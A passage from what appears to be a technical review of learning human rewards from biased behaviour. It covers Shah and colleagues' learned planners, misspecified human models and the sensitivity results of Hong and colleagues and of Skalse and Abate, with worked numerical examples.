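Majumdar and colleagues take the opposite view. They present the conditions for coherent risk measures as requirements of rationality and want machines to imitate a person's caution. Imitating caution makes sense for driving, since many slightly shorter journeys can't make up for a fatal crash. Caution can also be a reasonable response to not knowing the odds.

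Neither view is right about every kind of risk aversion. If the reward from money levels off, someone who takes the sure 40 is maximising expected reward and making no mistake. But this can't fully explain caution over small stakes. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that a reward curve that flattens fast enough to explain slight caution over moderate amounts implies absurd caution over large ones. Choices based on distorted probabilities are easier to call mistakes, at least if the person would choose differently once they understood the odds. So are choices that change when someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a missed gain. Caring most about the worst outcomes is the hardest to classify, because a well-informed person might still do so on reflection. Treating it as a preference seems the better default, but that is a normative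 assumption.

An assistant choosing once on the person's behalf needs this assumption. It should take the sure 40 if the person's reward function is a square root, and the gamble if the person only misjudges the odds. If the person cares about the worst half of outcomes, it should take the 40 only if it ought to respect that concern. Large models of human gambling choices could show which distortions are common, but not which ones people would want an assistant to correct.

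The disagreement matters less when the assistant makes many small choices. If it faces the same gamble 100 times, always taking the sure thing earns 4,000, while always gambling earns 5,000 on average and falls short of 4,000 only about 2% of the time. Someone whose reward is the square root of the total should prefer to gamble, because the expected reward is about 70.6, compared with 63.2 for the sure thing. Someone who cares only about the worst half of outcomes should also prefer to gamble, because those outcomes average about 4,600. An assistant that copied the person's single choice 100 times would serve neither of them, even if it fully respected their attitude to risk.

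## Learning the whole planner with a neural network

Psychologists and economists had described hyperbolic discounting, short horizons and distorted probabilities long before anyone tried to infer them with IRL. People probably have several of these biases at once, and others that nobody has described. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to act as the entire planner, without giving it a list of possible biases. If a demonstrator keeps making the same kind of mistake, training should adjust the network until it makes that mistake too.

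### A network with planning built in

A general-purpose network would need a very large number of examples to discover planning by itself. Shah and colleagues instead used a value iteration network, which already contains the steps of a planning algorithm. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, had noticed that value iteration, a standard way of computing optimal policies, needs only operations that image-recognition networks already perform. Value iteration repeats two steps:

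Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

V starts at zero everywhere, and each repetition carries the value of a reward one step further. The table shows V for a corridor with a reward of 1 at one end, which a person can collect at every step by staying there. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Repetitions | At the reward | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
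| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0.81 | 0 |

On a grid, a network can calculate Q with a convolution, which gives each square a weighted sum of the numbers in and around it. Each action has its own weights, which act as the discounted probabilities of landing in each neighbouring square. The network then takes the highest sum for each square as V. After repeating these steps a fixed number of times, it converts the final Q-values into action probabilities.

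A demonstrator's false beliefs can therefore appear as weights in the network. In the grids that Shah and colleagues used, a move slips sideways 20% of the time and γ is 0.95. If slips to either side are equally likely, the correct weights for moving right are 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 for the square on the right and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for each of the squares above and below. For someone who expects moves to succeed 95% of the time, the weights are about 0.90 and 0.02. Training can produce either set, depending on whose behaviour the network is fitted to.

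Hyperbolic discounting is harder for the network to represent, because the network uses the same weights in every repetition, which amounts to a constant discount factor. In a 2020 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah said his networks probably couldn't compute the biases exactly but would come very close.

Building the planning steps into a network helps it solve unfamiliar mazes. Tamar and colleagues trained networks to copy shortest paths on 28-by-28 grids and tested them on new grids. The value iteration network reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 77% for an image network without a planning loop. The image network nevertheless predicted slightly more of the individual actions correctly (91% against 89%). The value iteration network made its errors at less important points on the route.

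The number of repetitions limits how far ahead the network can plan. Tamar and colleagues used 20 repetitions for 16-by-16 grids, because a reward L steps away can influence the plan only after at least L repetitions. Shah and colleagues used only 10 for 14-by-14 grids, where walking between opposite corners takes at least 26 moves. Their network could therefore miss distant rewards even when the demonstrator it was copying took them into account. Shah told Filan that he thought the horizon was too short to represent optimal planning exactly.

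### Training the planner, the rewards or both

Shah and colleagues measure how badly a planner and a set of rewards explain behaviour with a single formula, the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, R) = −Σ π(a | s) ln f(a | s, θ, R)

Here π is the demonstrator's policy, f is the network's policy and θ stands for the network's weights. The sum runs over all actions, squares and tasks. If the demonstrator always moves right in some square and the network gives that move a probability of 80%, the square adds 0.22 to the loss. If the network gives it 10%, the square adds 2.30.

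Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing numbers in small steps. It can work backwards through the whole network, including the planning loop, so a researcher can choose which numbers to change:

- To train the planner, hold the rewards fixed and change the weights.
- To infer the rewards, hold the weights fixed and change the rewards.
- To do both together, change the weights and the rewards at every step.

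Nothing in the loss compares the inferred rewards with the true ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem applies to joint training. For example, the loss stays the same if we flip the sign of every reward and of every weight that the network applies directly to the rewards. Shah and colleagues also penalise large weights to keep the planner simple, but that penalty depends on the squares of the weights, so flipping their signs doesn't change it either.

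### The assumptions behind the two algorithms

Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, so they use one network for all the tasks. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define "the same" formally, so the assumption relies on neural networks tending to learn simple rules.

It is also a strong assumption about people. Shah and colleagues expect it to hold for variations of one task but not for very different tasks, because people have special habits for particular kinds of problem. Kim and colleagues point out that even one person's planning depth varies from state to state. A network could learn this if the depth depended on something in the world model, such as the number of routes available, but not if it depended on how tired the person was.

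Sharing a planner doesn't rule out the reversed rewards, so each algorithm adds another assumption. Algorithm 1 assumes that the researcher knows the rewards in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes the weights, and then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. This training rules out a planner that minimises reward, because such a planner would predict the wrong actions in the known-reward tasks.

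Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and needs no known rewards from the demonstrator. It has three stages:

1. Simulate an optimal agent in randomly generated tasks and train the network to copy it.
2. Infer provisional rewards from the real demonstrator's behaviour, using this network as the planner.
3. Train the planner and the rewards together from that starting point.

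The starting point probably works because gradient descent is unlikely to turn an optimal planner into one that minimises reward. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the loss, and the weights on the rewards would have to pass through zero, where the network's predictions are poor because they don't depend on the rewards.

Filan objected that this is an imprecise way to use the assumption, because how far the planner can drift from optimality depends on details such as the length of training. He suggested penalising the distance from the optimal planner's weights θ₀ directly, which would mean minimising

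L(θ, R) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where λ sets how strongly the researcher believes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said that he had simply used the first approach that occurred to him.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. Each grid had seven squares with a reward or penalty, and at least half of its squares were free of walls.

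One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators discounted hyperbolically, and the myopic one looked only a short distance ahead. The overconfident demonstrator overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, so it took short routes beside penalties. The underconfident one underestimated that chance and made needless detours. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which applied the Boltzmann formula to its Q-values.

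Every demonstrator supplied 8,000 policies, one for each grid. The researchers gave Algorithm 1 the rewards for 7,000 grids and tested it on the other 1,000. They gave Algorithm 2 no rewards for any of the 8,000 grids, but first trained it to copy 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent. They averaged all results over ten runs with different random seeds.

These data are much richer than what a researcher could collect by watching a person. A policy gives the probability of every action in every square. Each grid has at least 98 open squares, so 8,000 policies describe at least 784,000 choices.

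For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to copy either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and then used it to infer rewards. These versions assume how the demonstrator plans instead of learning it, but they have the same limitations as the learned planners because they use the same kind of network.

The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that each method recovered. The averages for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise come from the paper's individual results.

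| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (optimal start) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Both learning algorithms did better on average than either assumption, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But much of the gain came from coping with noise. Without noise, learning the planner was hardly better than assuming an optimal demonstrator.

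A complete policy shows whether the demonstrator acts randomly, so a researcher could handle the noise in this experiment without learning a planner. They could assume optimality for the demonstrators without noise and Boltzmann rationality for the noisy ones. This rule would earn 85.7% on average, almost as much as Algorithm 2. The next table compares the rule with Algorithm 1 for each bias.

| Demonstrator | Rule, no noise | Algorithm 1, no noise | Rule, noise | Algorithm 1, noise |
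|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 91.1 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 91.8 | 74.5 | 98.8 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 81.0 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 |

Learning the planner clearly helped Algorithm 1 with the hyperbolic discounters, especially the noisy ones, and helped a little with the noisy myopic demonstrator. With the overconfident demonstrators, Algorithm 1 did about five points worse than the rule, even though the network's weights can represent overconfidence more directly than any other bias. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn some biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards, but it doesn't show that this works for biases in general.

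The score also makes it hard to tell whether the network learned a bias. Shah explained to Filan that a good score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who takes a strange route to that square still reveals where it is, so a method that ignores the bias can score well. But the myopic demonstrator may never reach the square, and assuming optimality worked worst for it among the six demonstrators without noise.

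Algorithm 1 recovered more reward from the noisy hyperbolic discounters than from the optimal demonstrator. One likely reason is that the probabilities in a noisy policy indicate how much better one action is than another, while an optimal policy shows only which action is best. A bias can also make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the nearby rewards are, but an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which reward is larger.

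Shah was surprised that known rewards didn't help more. Algorithm 1 beat Algorithm 2 by only 3.1 points on average, and the noisy hyperbolic discounters account for all of that lead. On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead, at 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefited from starting with an optimal planner, since most demonstrators were close to optimal. Starting Algorithm 1 from the same planner would combine the two assumptions, but they don't report trying it.

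### Better predictions with meaningless rewards

Shah and colleagues trained the planner and rewards together without the optimal start to find out how much it mattered. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum on average. Planning with a random reward function would earn about zero, because the grids contain penalties as well as rewards.

Most runs must have found rewards that were close to neither the true rewards nor their opposites. If half the runs had found the true rewards and half their exact opposites, the margin of error would have been nearly 30 points, but it was only 3.7.

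The paper reports exactly the same score and margin of error for all twelve demonstrators without explaining why. The failure doesn't depend on those figures, though, because a version that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards also failed without the optimal start, earning between −0.8% and −8.7%.

The failed methods still predicted behaviour well, even in new grids. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

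| Method | Actions predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together, no optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Trained alternately, no optimal start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |

Joint training without the optimal start predicted all twelve demonstrators better than any other method, but it recovered almost none of the reward. The alternating version without the optimal start predicted about as well as Algorithm 2, but the rewards it inferred were worse than having no reward estimate at all.

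Joint training can achieve this with a reward map whose numbers don't represent what each square is worth, as long as they help this particular network choose the right actions. An optimal planner that treats those numbers as rewards will then head for squares the demonstrator never wanted. The optimal start and the known-reward tasks prevent this by giving the numbers a meaning before the researcher tries to infer any unknown rewards.

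### The cost of approximate planning

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps somewhat, but that far more is lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator. With an exact planner, slightly softened so that gradient descent could work through it, the inferred rewards earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2.

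The 86.2% appears to be a mistake. In the paper's full results, it is the score for alternating training with an optimal start. Algorithm 2, which trains the planner and rewards together, scored 88.5%. Correcting this reduces the gap between Algorithm 2 and the exact planner from 11.9 points to 9.6, which is still large.

The full results are a bigger problem for the conclusion. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms. It earned 8.7% on each of the noisy optimal and noisy overconfident demonstrators, and about 48% on each of the noisy hyperbolic discounters.

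These failures probably came from assuming too little noise, not from exact calculation. On every noisy demonstrator, the exact planner scored within six points of the network that assumed optimality, which seems to have failed for the same reason. An exact planner with a suitable noise parameter α might have done much better, but Shah and colleagues don't report one.

Whether their conclusion holds therefore depends on the researcher's knowledge of how noisy the demonstrator is. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averaged 95.3% even though it ignored their biases, while Algorithm 1 averaged 86.5%. Here, approximate planning clearly reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. For the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 48.1% and Algorithm 1 averaged 92.5%, so learning the planner was far better than using an exact planner with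 the wrong assumption about noise.

A researcher could again choose a method by checking whether the demonstrator's policy was random. Using the exact planner for demonstrators without noise and the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality for the others would average 90.3%, slightly more than Algorithm 1, without learning biases or using any known rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and existing knowledge of human biases. In their own experiment, knowing which demonstrators were noisy was enough to match their best algorithm.

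### Inferring rewards without a planner

A researcher with enough known-reward tasks may not need to learn a planner at all. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such tasks to predict the rewards directly from the demonstrator's behaviour, minimising squared error. The trained network can then be used to predict rewards from behaviour in tasks where the rewards are unknown.

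Schwarzer and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with the original code where possible, using 30 random seeds instead of ten. They trained their network on 5,000 tasks with known rewards and used another 2,000 to choose the best version. It came close to the maximum score for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. The demonstrators' policies must therefore have contained almost all the information needed to find a good course of action. Schwarzer and colleagues think Algorithm 1 lost some of it because it had to approximate the demonstrator's planner and then work backwards through the approximation. If so, the drop in performance that Shah and colleagues measured comes from their particular approach, and learning from data doesn't have to reduce performance as much.

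The direct method doesn't remove the ambiguity between reward functions. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, its prediction approaches the average of the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that in the known-reward tasks, people who walk to the kitchen want coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time, and that getting the right drink is worth 1. When someone new walks to the kitchen, the network predicts a reward of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. Serving coffee is then the best choice on average, but it is wrong for three people in ten, or for most people if the new group mostly wants tea.

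Knowing the rewards for some tasks makes it possible to learn from demonstrators who are far from optimal. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled the mirror image of its goal. Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards from these movements and trained a new robot on them. They scored the new robot on its average distance from the goal, where 1 means at the goal and 0 means as far away as at the start. With 1,280 known-reward tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods that assume competent demonstrations all scored below zero.

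The direct method needs many known rewards to do this. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score fell to 0.50. In a harder task, where the robot had to pick up and move an object, the same reduction cut the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same kind of demonstrator as the training data. Because it never learns a planner, it doesn't identify the demonstrator's bias or predict how the demonstrator would act if the environment changed.

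### From simulations to people

Nobody appears to have repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with real people or with a more accurate planning network. Schwarzer and colleagues also used simulated demonstrators, and took the known rewards from the simulator. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards with real people in their spacecraft game, but learned only the players' beliefs about the game's physics and assumed the rest of the planner.

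Collecting known rewards from people would be difficult, because a researcher can pay participants to reach a target but doesn't know exactly how much they value the money. Filan suggested paying in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected reward, however that person feels about money. But this doesn't hold for people who distort probabilities, as many do in the gambling experiments that support prospect theory. The researcher would have to assume that participants don't have this bias before trying to learn their other biases.

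Shah began the work believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. By the time of the interview, he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He preferred systems that stay uncertain about what people want, ask questions and check their plans, with observed behaviour as only a small part of the evidence. He said he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI.

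Shah had also become more sympathetic to assuming Boltzmann rationality. He thought a useful model of a person mainly has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions higher probabilities, and that the Boltzmann formula does both. He still expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases, and to make people's systematic errors look like things they want.

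## What a wrong model of the person costs

Any planner that a researcher assumes or learns will differ somewhat from the person's real one, so researchers need to know how accurate it must be for the inferred reward to be useful. Steinhardt and Evans warned in 2017 that even a slightly wrong model of the person could favour a very wrong reward function. In one of their examples, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work carries a penalty of 1 whichever day it is done, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay. The person waits until the ninth day to do the work, and the researcher wants to infer how much finishing is worth to them.

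An unbiased planner would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting saves no effort. After six days, a model that assumes such a planner, with an unknown amount of noise, assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person does the work, the model can fit the nine days only as very noisy behaviour, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

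### Changing one part of the planner

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan use their changes to the equation for Q to compare how different biases affect inference. Each example below uses one possible strength of the bias.

| Part changed | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random error | The Boltzmann formula replaces the maximum |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | An 80% chance feels like 94% |
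| Probabilities | Optimism | An even chance of 1 or nothing feels like a 73% chance of 1 |
| Rewards | Loss aversion | Losing 1 counts twice as much as gaining 1 |
| Sum of present and future rewards | Caring only about the best moment | Rewards of 3 and 2 count as 3 |
| Weight on the future | Myopia | Rewards more than five steps away count for nothing |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the exact planner, so the results show the most a person's behaviour could reveal. With 30 observed steps, every bias except loss aversion improved the observer's inference of the reward at some strength, compared with observing an optimal person. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

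A biased person's behaviour may depend more on what they want than an optimal person's does, as with the optimist near the dangerous hole. Random error can also help an observer infer what someone wants. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 more than another. An optimal person always picks it, but a Boltzmann-rational person with α = 1 picks it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, so an observer who knows α can tell the four cases apart with enough data.

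Myopia had a similar effect in a driving simulation with four equally likely reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their rewards, while those who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The table gives the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function. Assigning equal probability to all four gives a log loss of 1.386.

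| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Counting how many of the four reward functions lead to each action gives figures close to these. If one leads to overtaking and three to merging, the average loss is 0.824. If two lead to each, it is 0.693.

### Ignoring the bias

The advantage disappears if the observer models the person's planning incorrectly. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

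The hiker plans only three steps ahead, and so always turns left to the bench, worth 1, instead of right to the more distant viewpoint. Suppose the viewpoint is worth either 0.5 or 3, and the observer initially considers these equally likely. After seeing three left turns, an observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner with α = 1 is 99.3% confident that the viewpoint is worth 0.5. If it is worth 3, the probability the observer assigns to the true value has fallen from 50% to 0.7%. Averaged over the two possible values, the observer's log loss rises from 0.69 to 2.49.

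An approximately correct model of the planner can avoid this. An observer who wrongly thinks the hiker plans two or four steps ahead still knows that a left turn isn't evidence of how much the hiker values the viewpoint. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing a short horizon with heavy discounting did less harm than ignoring myopia.

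### Fitting the noise level

Chan and colleagues fixed the Boltzmann model's α at 10 in the random environments, which treats people as fairly reliable. Part of the harm they measured may therefore come from assuming too little noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, tests whether fitting α reduces that harm.

Ghosal and colleagues first ask the person to act on four known reward functions, five times each. They choose the α that best fits these responses and use it to infer an unknown reward function from five more. In simulated grids, this worked much better than assuming α = 1 when people were very noisy, and about as well as knowing the true α. The researchers report that fitting α also helped when people had systematic biases, and in a study with real people.

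Under the Boltzmann formula, if α is set too high, a single mistake by the person can almost rule out the true reward function. If a choice is worth 2 less to the person than the best option, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−2α). This bound is 14% at α = 1 but only 0.005% at α = 5.

Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is a best fit whatever α the researcher assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. If one option is worth 1 more than another and the person picks it, the true difference of 1 gives that choice a probability of 73% at α = 1, but a difference of 2 gives it 88%, so it fits the choice better. Their simulations still support the practical advice to err towards a low α.

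The right α also depends on how people give feedback. Someone may steer a robot badly but reliably say which of two routes is better, so Ghosal and colleagues fit α separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop the robot. Even when α is the same for all three types of feedback, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations if α is low and less informative if α is high.

Assuming a low α slows learning. If two options are nearly equal in value, a researcher who assumes α = 0.1 needs about 100 times as many choices to become as certain as one who assumes α = 1. A low α only delays the wrong conclusion about the hiker, from three left turns to 36.

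Calibration can prevent this error if it exposes the bias. Suppose the researcher first puts a known reward of 3 at the viewpoint. The hiker still turns left every time, so the best-fitting α is 0, and the researcher learns nothing from later left turns. Calibrating with nearby rewards would give a high α, because the hiker always chooses correctly among those, and the researcher would be confident in a wrong estimate of the viewpoint's reward.

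### When a better model gives a better reward

If small errors in the planner could always ruin the inferred reward, there would be little point in improving it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which this doesn't happen. They measure the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over the person's actions of

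ln [ person's probability of the action / model's probability of the action ]

It is zero when the two policies match. The reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred values of the reward function's unknown parameters.

Their first result is pessimistic. If actions can vary continuously, then for any model and any data there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward function the model gets wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error.

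In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers low numbers but is strangely drawn to a tiny range near 1. If the researcher sees only one choice and it falls in that range, the researcher concludes that the person likes high numbers. Yet the researcher's model is close to the person's actual behaviour on average, because the two differ noticeably only in that range.

Such data would be rare. In the example, the attraction makes numbers in the range a billion times more likely relative to the others. If the person still picks a number in the range only once in 1,000 choices, the divergence is about 0.02, but the researcher would be misled only if the data included that one choice. Hong and colleagues also consider this case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data.

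Their second result gives a limit on the error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. If the model is accurate, the true reward fits nearly as well as the best-fitting one, so the two rewards must be close.

The limit requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, it can't become more attractive again as the reward increases further. Ordinary planning can violate this. Hong and colleagues describe a grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

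The limit can also be loose. In a Boltzmann-rational model with α = 1 and two options, if the researcher knows that the options' values differ by at most 2, a divergence of 0.01 limits the error in the inferred difference to 0.44. If the values might differ by up to 5, the limit rises to 1.7, because c is much smaller when one option is nearly always chosen.

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself. If the model uses the discount factor γ and the person uses γ*, the divergence is at most

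2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ*) ]

One of their grids has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person with a discount factor of 0.97, the formula gives a limit of 500. Even a model that gave each of the person's actions a probability of one in a million would have a divergence of about 14, so the limit is useless here.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three grids, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted too heavily, and the researcher had to infer the reward at the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the position of the landing pad had to be inferred. It held both for players who misjudged the thrusters and for those who were still learning.

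They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. They then modelled the player as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased.

This shows that a slightly wrong model didn't cause a large error in the reward. But the mixture ends at exactly the policy it is supposed to model, so the error had to become small eventually. A researcher who improves a model of people by adding one bias at a time may not approach the right model so directly. Each reward function in the experiments also had only one unknown number.

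### When nearly right is not enough

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model tolerates when the researcher knows the person's complete policy. The Boltzmann-rational model infers a reward function whose best policy is correct if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. That reward function ranks all policies correctly only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though the assumed α may be wrong. A model that assumes optimality tolerates no errors.

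Finding the best policy may not be enough if circumstances change. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a person picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. The Boltzmann-rational model correctly ranks the first option highest, but it ranks the third above the second. If the first option becomes unavailable, a machine using the inferred rewards will choose the third, which is the worst.

Skalse and Abate also found that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities remove the guarantee of finding the best policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that nearly correct values do not guarantee similar policies, contrary to their earlier presumption. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them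 in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the learned reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

An example based on theirs shows why. Someone can go straight home, for a reward of 0, or visit a friend on the way. The visit is worth 5 to them, and their discount factor is 0.95, but the researcher assumes 0.96. One reward function that fits their behaviour under this assumption gives −955 for reaching the friend's house and 1,000 for getting home from there. With the researcher's discount factor, the visit is worth −955 + 0.96 × 1,000 = 5. With the person's own discount factor, it is worth −955 + 0.95 × 1,000 = −5, so a machine that combined this reward function with the correct discount factor would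 advise against the visit.

Transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a move is equally likely to land straight ahead, to the left or to the right. A reward of 1 wherever it lands has the same average as a reward of −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for landing on either side. If moves always land straight ahead, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives −1.

### Why both results hold

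The optimistic and pessimistic results make different assumptions about what the reward function could be. In the friend example, the researcher can add 1 to the second reward and subtract 0.96 from the first without changing the fit. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that exactly one reward function fits best and that the fit worsens in every direction away from it. Their experiments also had only one unknown number, so the problem couldn't arise there either.

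Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate the assumption of a unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity usually holds. Both objections are fair, but the pessimistic result also depends on unlikely reward functions. If the reward for getting home from the friend's house must be between −10 and 10, the visit is worth between 4.9 and 5.1 with the person's own discount factor, so the researcher's small error does little harm. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward function is still among them.

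The two papers also measure error differently. Suppose one option is worth 0.01 more than another, but the researcher infers that it is worth 0.01 less. At α = 1, the person picks it 50.25% of the time under the true values and 49.75% under the inferred ones, so a tiny error in the policy is enough to cause the mistake. Hong and colleagues' measure gives a squared error of 0.0004, while Skalse and Abate's gives the largest possible error because the ranking is reversed. For a single choice between these options, the smaller figure is a better guide to the harm, since the person loses only 0.01. The ranking matters more if a machine will use the reward function to search for the best policy among many.

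Improving the planner is therefore most likely to help when the researcher knows the general form of the reward function and has only a few numbers to infer. If the reward could be anything in every state, even a nearly perfect planner guarantees very little.

### Limiting mistakes without modelling them

A researcher can avoid specifying a planner by assuming only a limit on how costly people's mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward function. They keep every reward function R for which each demonstrator k satisfies

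best possible total under R − demonstrator's total under R ≤ εₖ

If εₖ is 0, the demonstrator is optimal. A larger value allows any mixture of biases and random errors, as long as the total loss stays within the limit.

The smoker example shows the loss of precision. Let the rewards for smoking and refraining lie between −1 and 1, and suppose smoking is at most 0.5 worse than refraining. Either option could then be the better one. Lowering the limit to 0 rules out smoking being a mistake, and raising it to 2 allows every reward function, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The limit therefore serves as the normative assumption, and the smoker's behaviour can't determine it.

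Observing more demonstrators can narrow down the possible reward functions, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward function. As the number of demonstrators grew from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. The maximum-entropy method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including the long routes they take because they don't know the shortcuts. But it used a fixed noise level, and fitting the level might have helped.

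The researchers also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The method produces a set of reward functions, and someone still has to choose one. The set always includes a constant reward function, which fits any behaviour. Kim and colleagues also assume that some known policy, such as acting at random, is much worse than the demonstrators' policy, and they choose the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform it most.

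The researcher also has to supply the limits. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward function, while loose ones may leave too many possibilities. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. To check whether a tighter limit has improved the reward inferred for a real person, the researcher needs some independent evidence of what that person wants.

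## Learning the bias from separate data and from interventions

Independent evidence of what people want is easiest to get in a laboratory, where the researcher decides what each choice pays. The researcher can measure people's mistakes there and assume they make the same kinds elsewhere, as in the known-reward tasks of Reddy and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues. Psychologists now have enough data to train neural networks on real people's choices.

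*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) proposes such networks as planners for robotics. An engineer may care less about the mental processes behind people's choices than about whether the network predicts those choices accurately and still works in new situations.

### Gambles with stated payoffs

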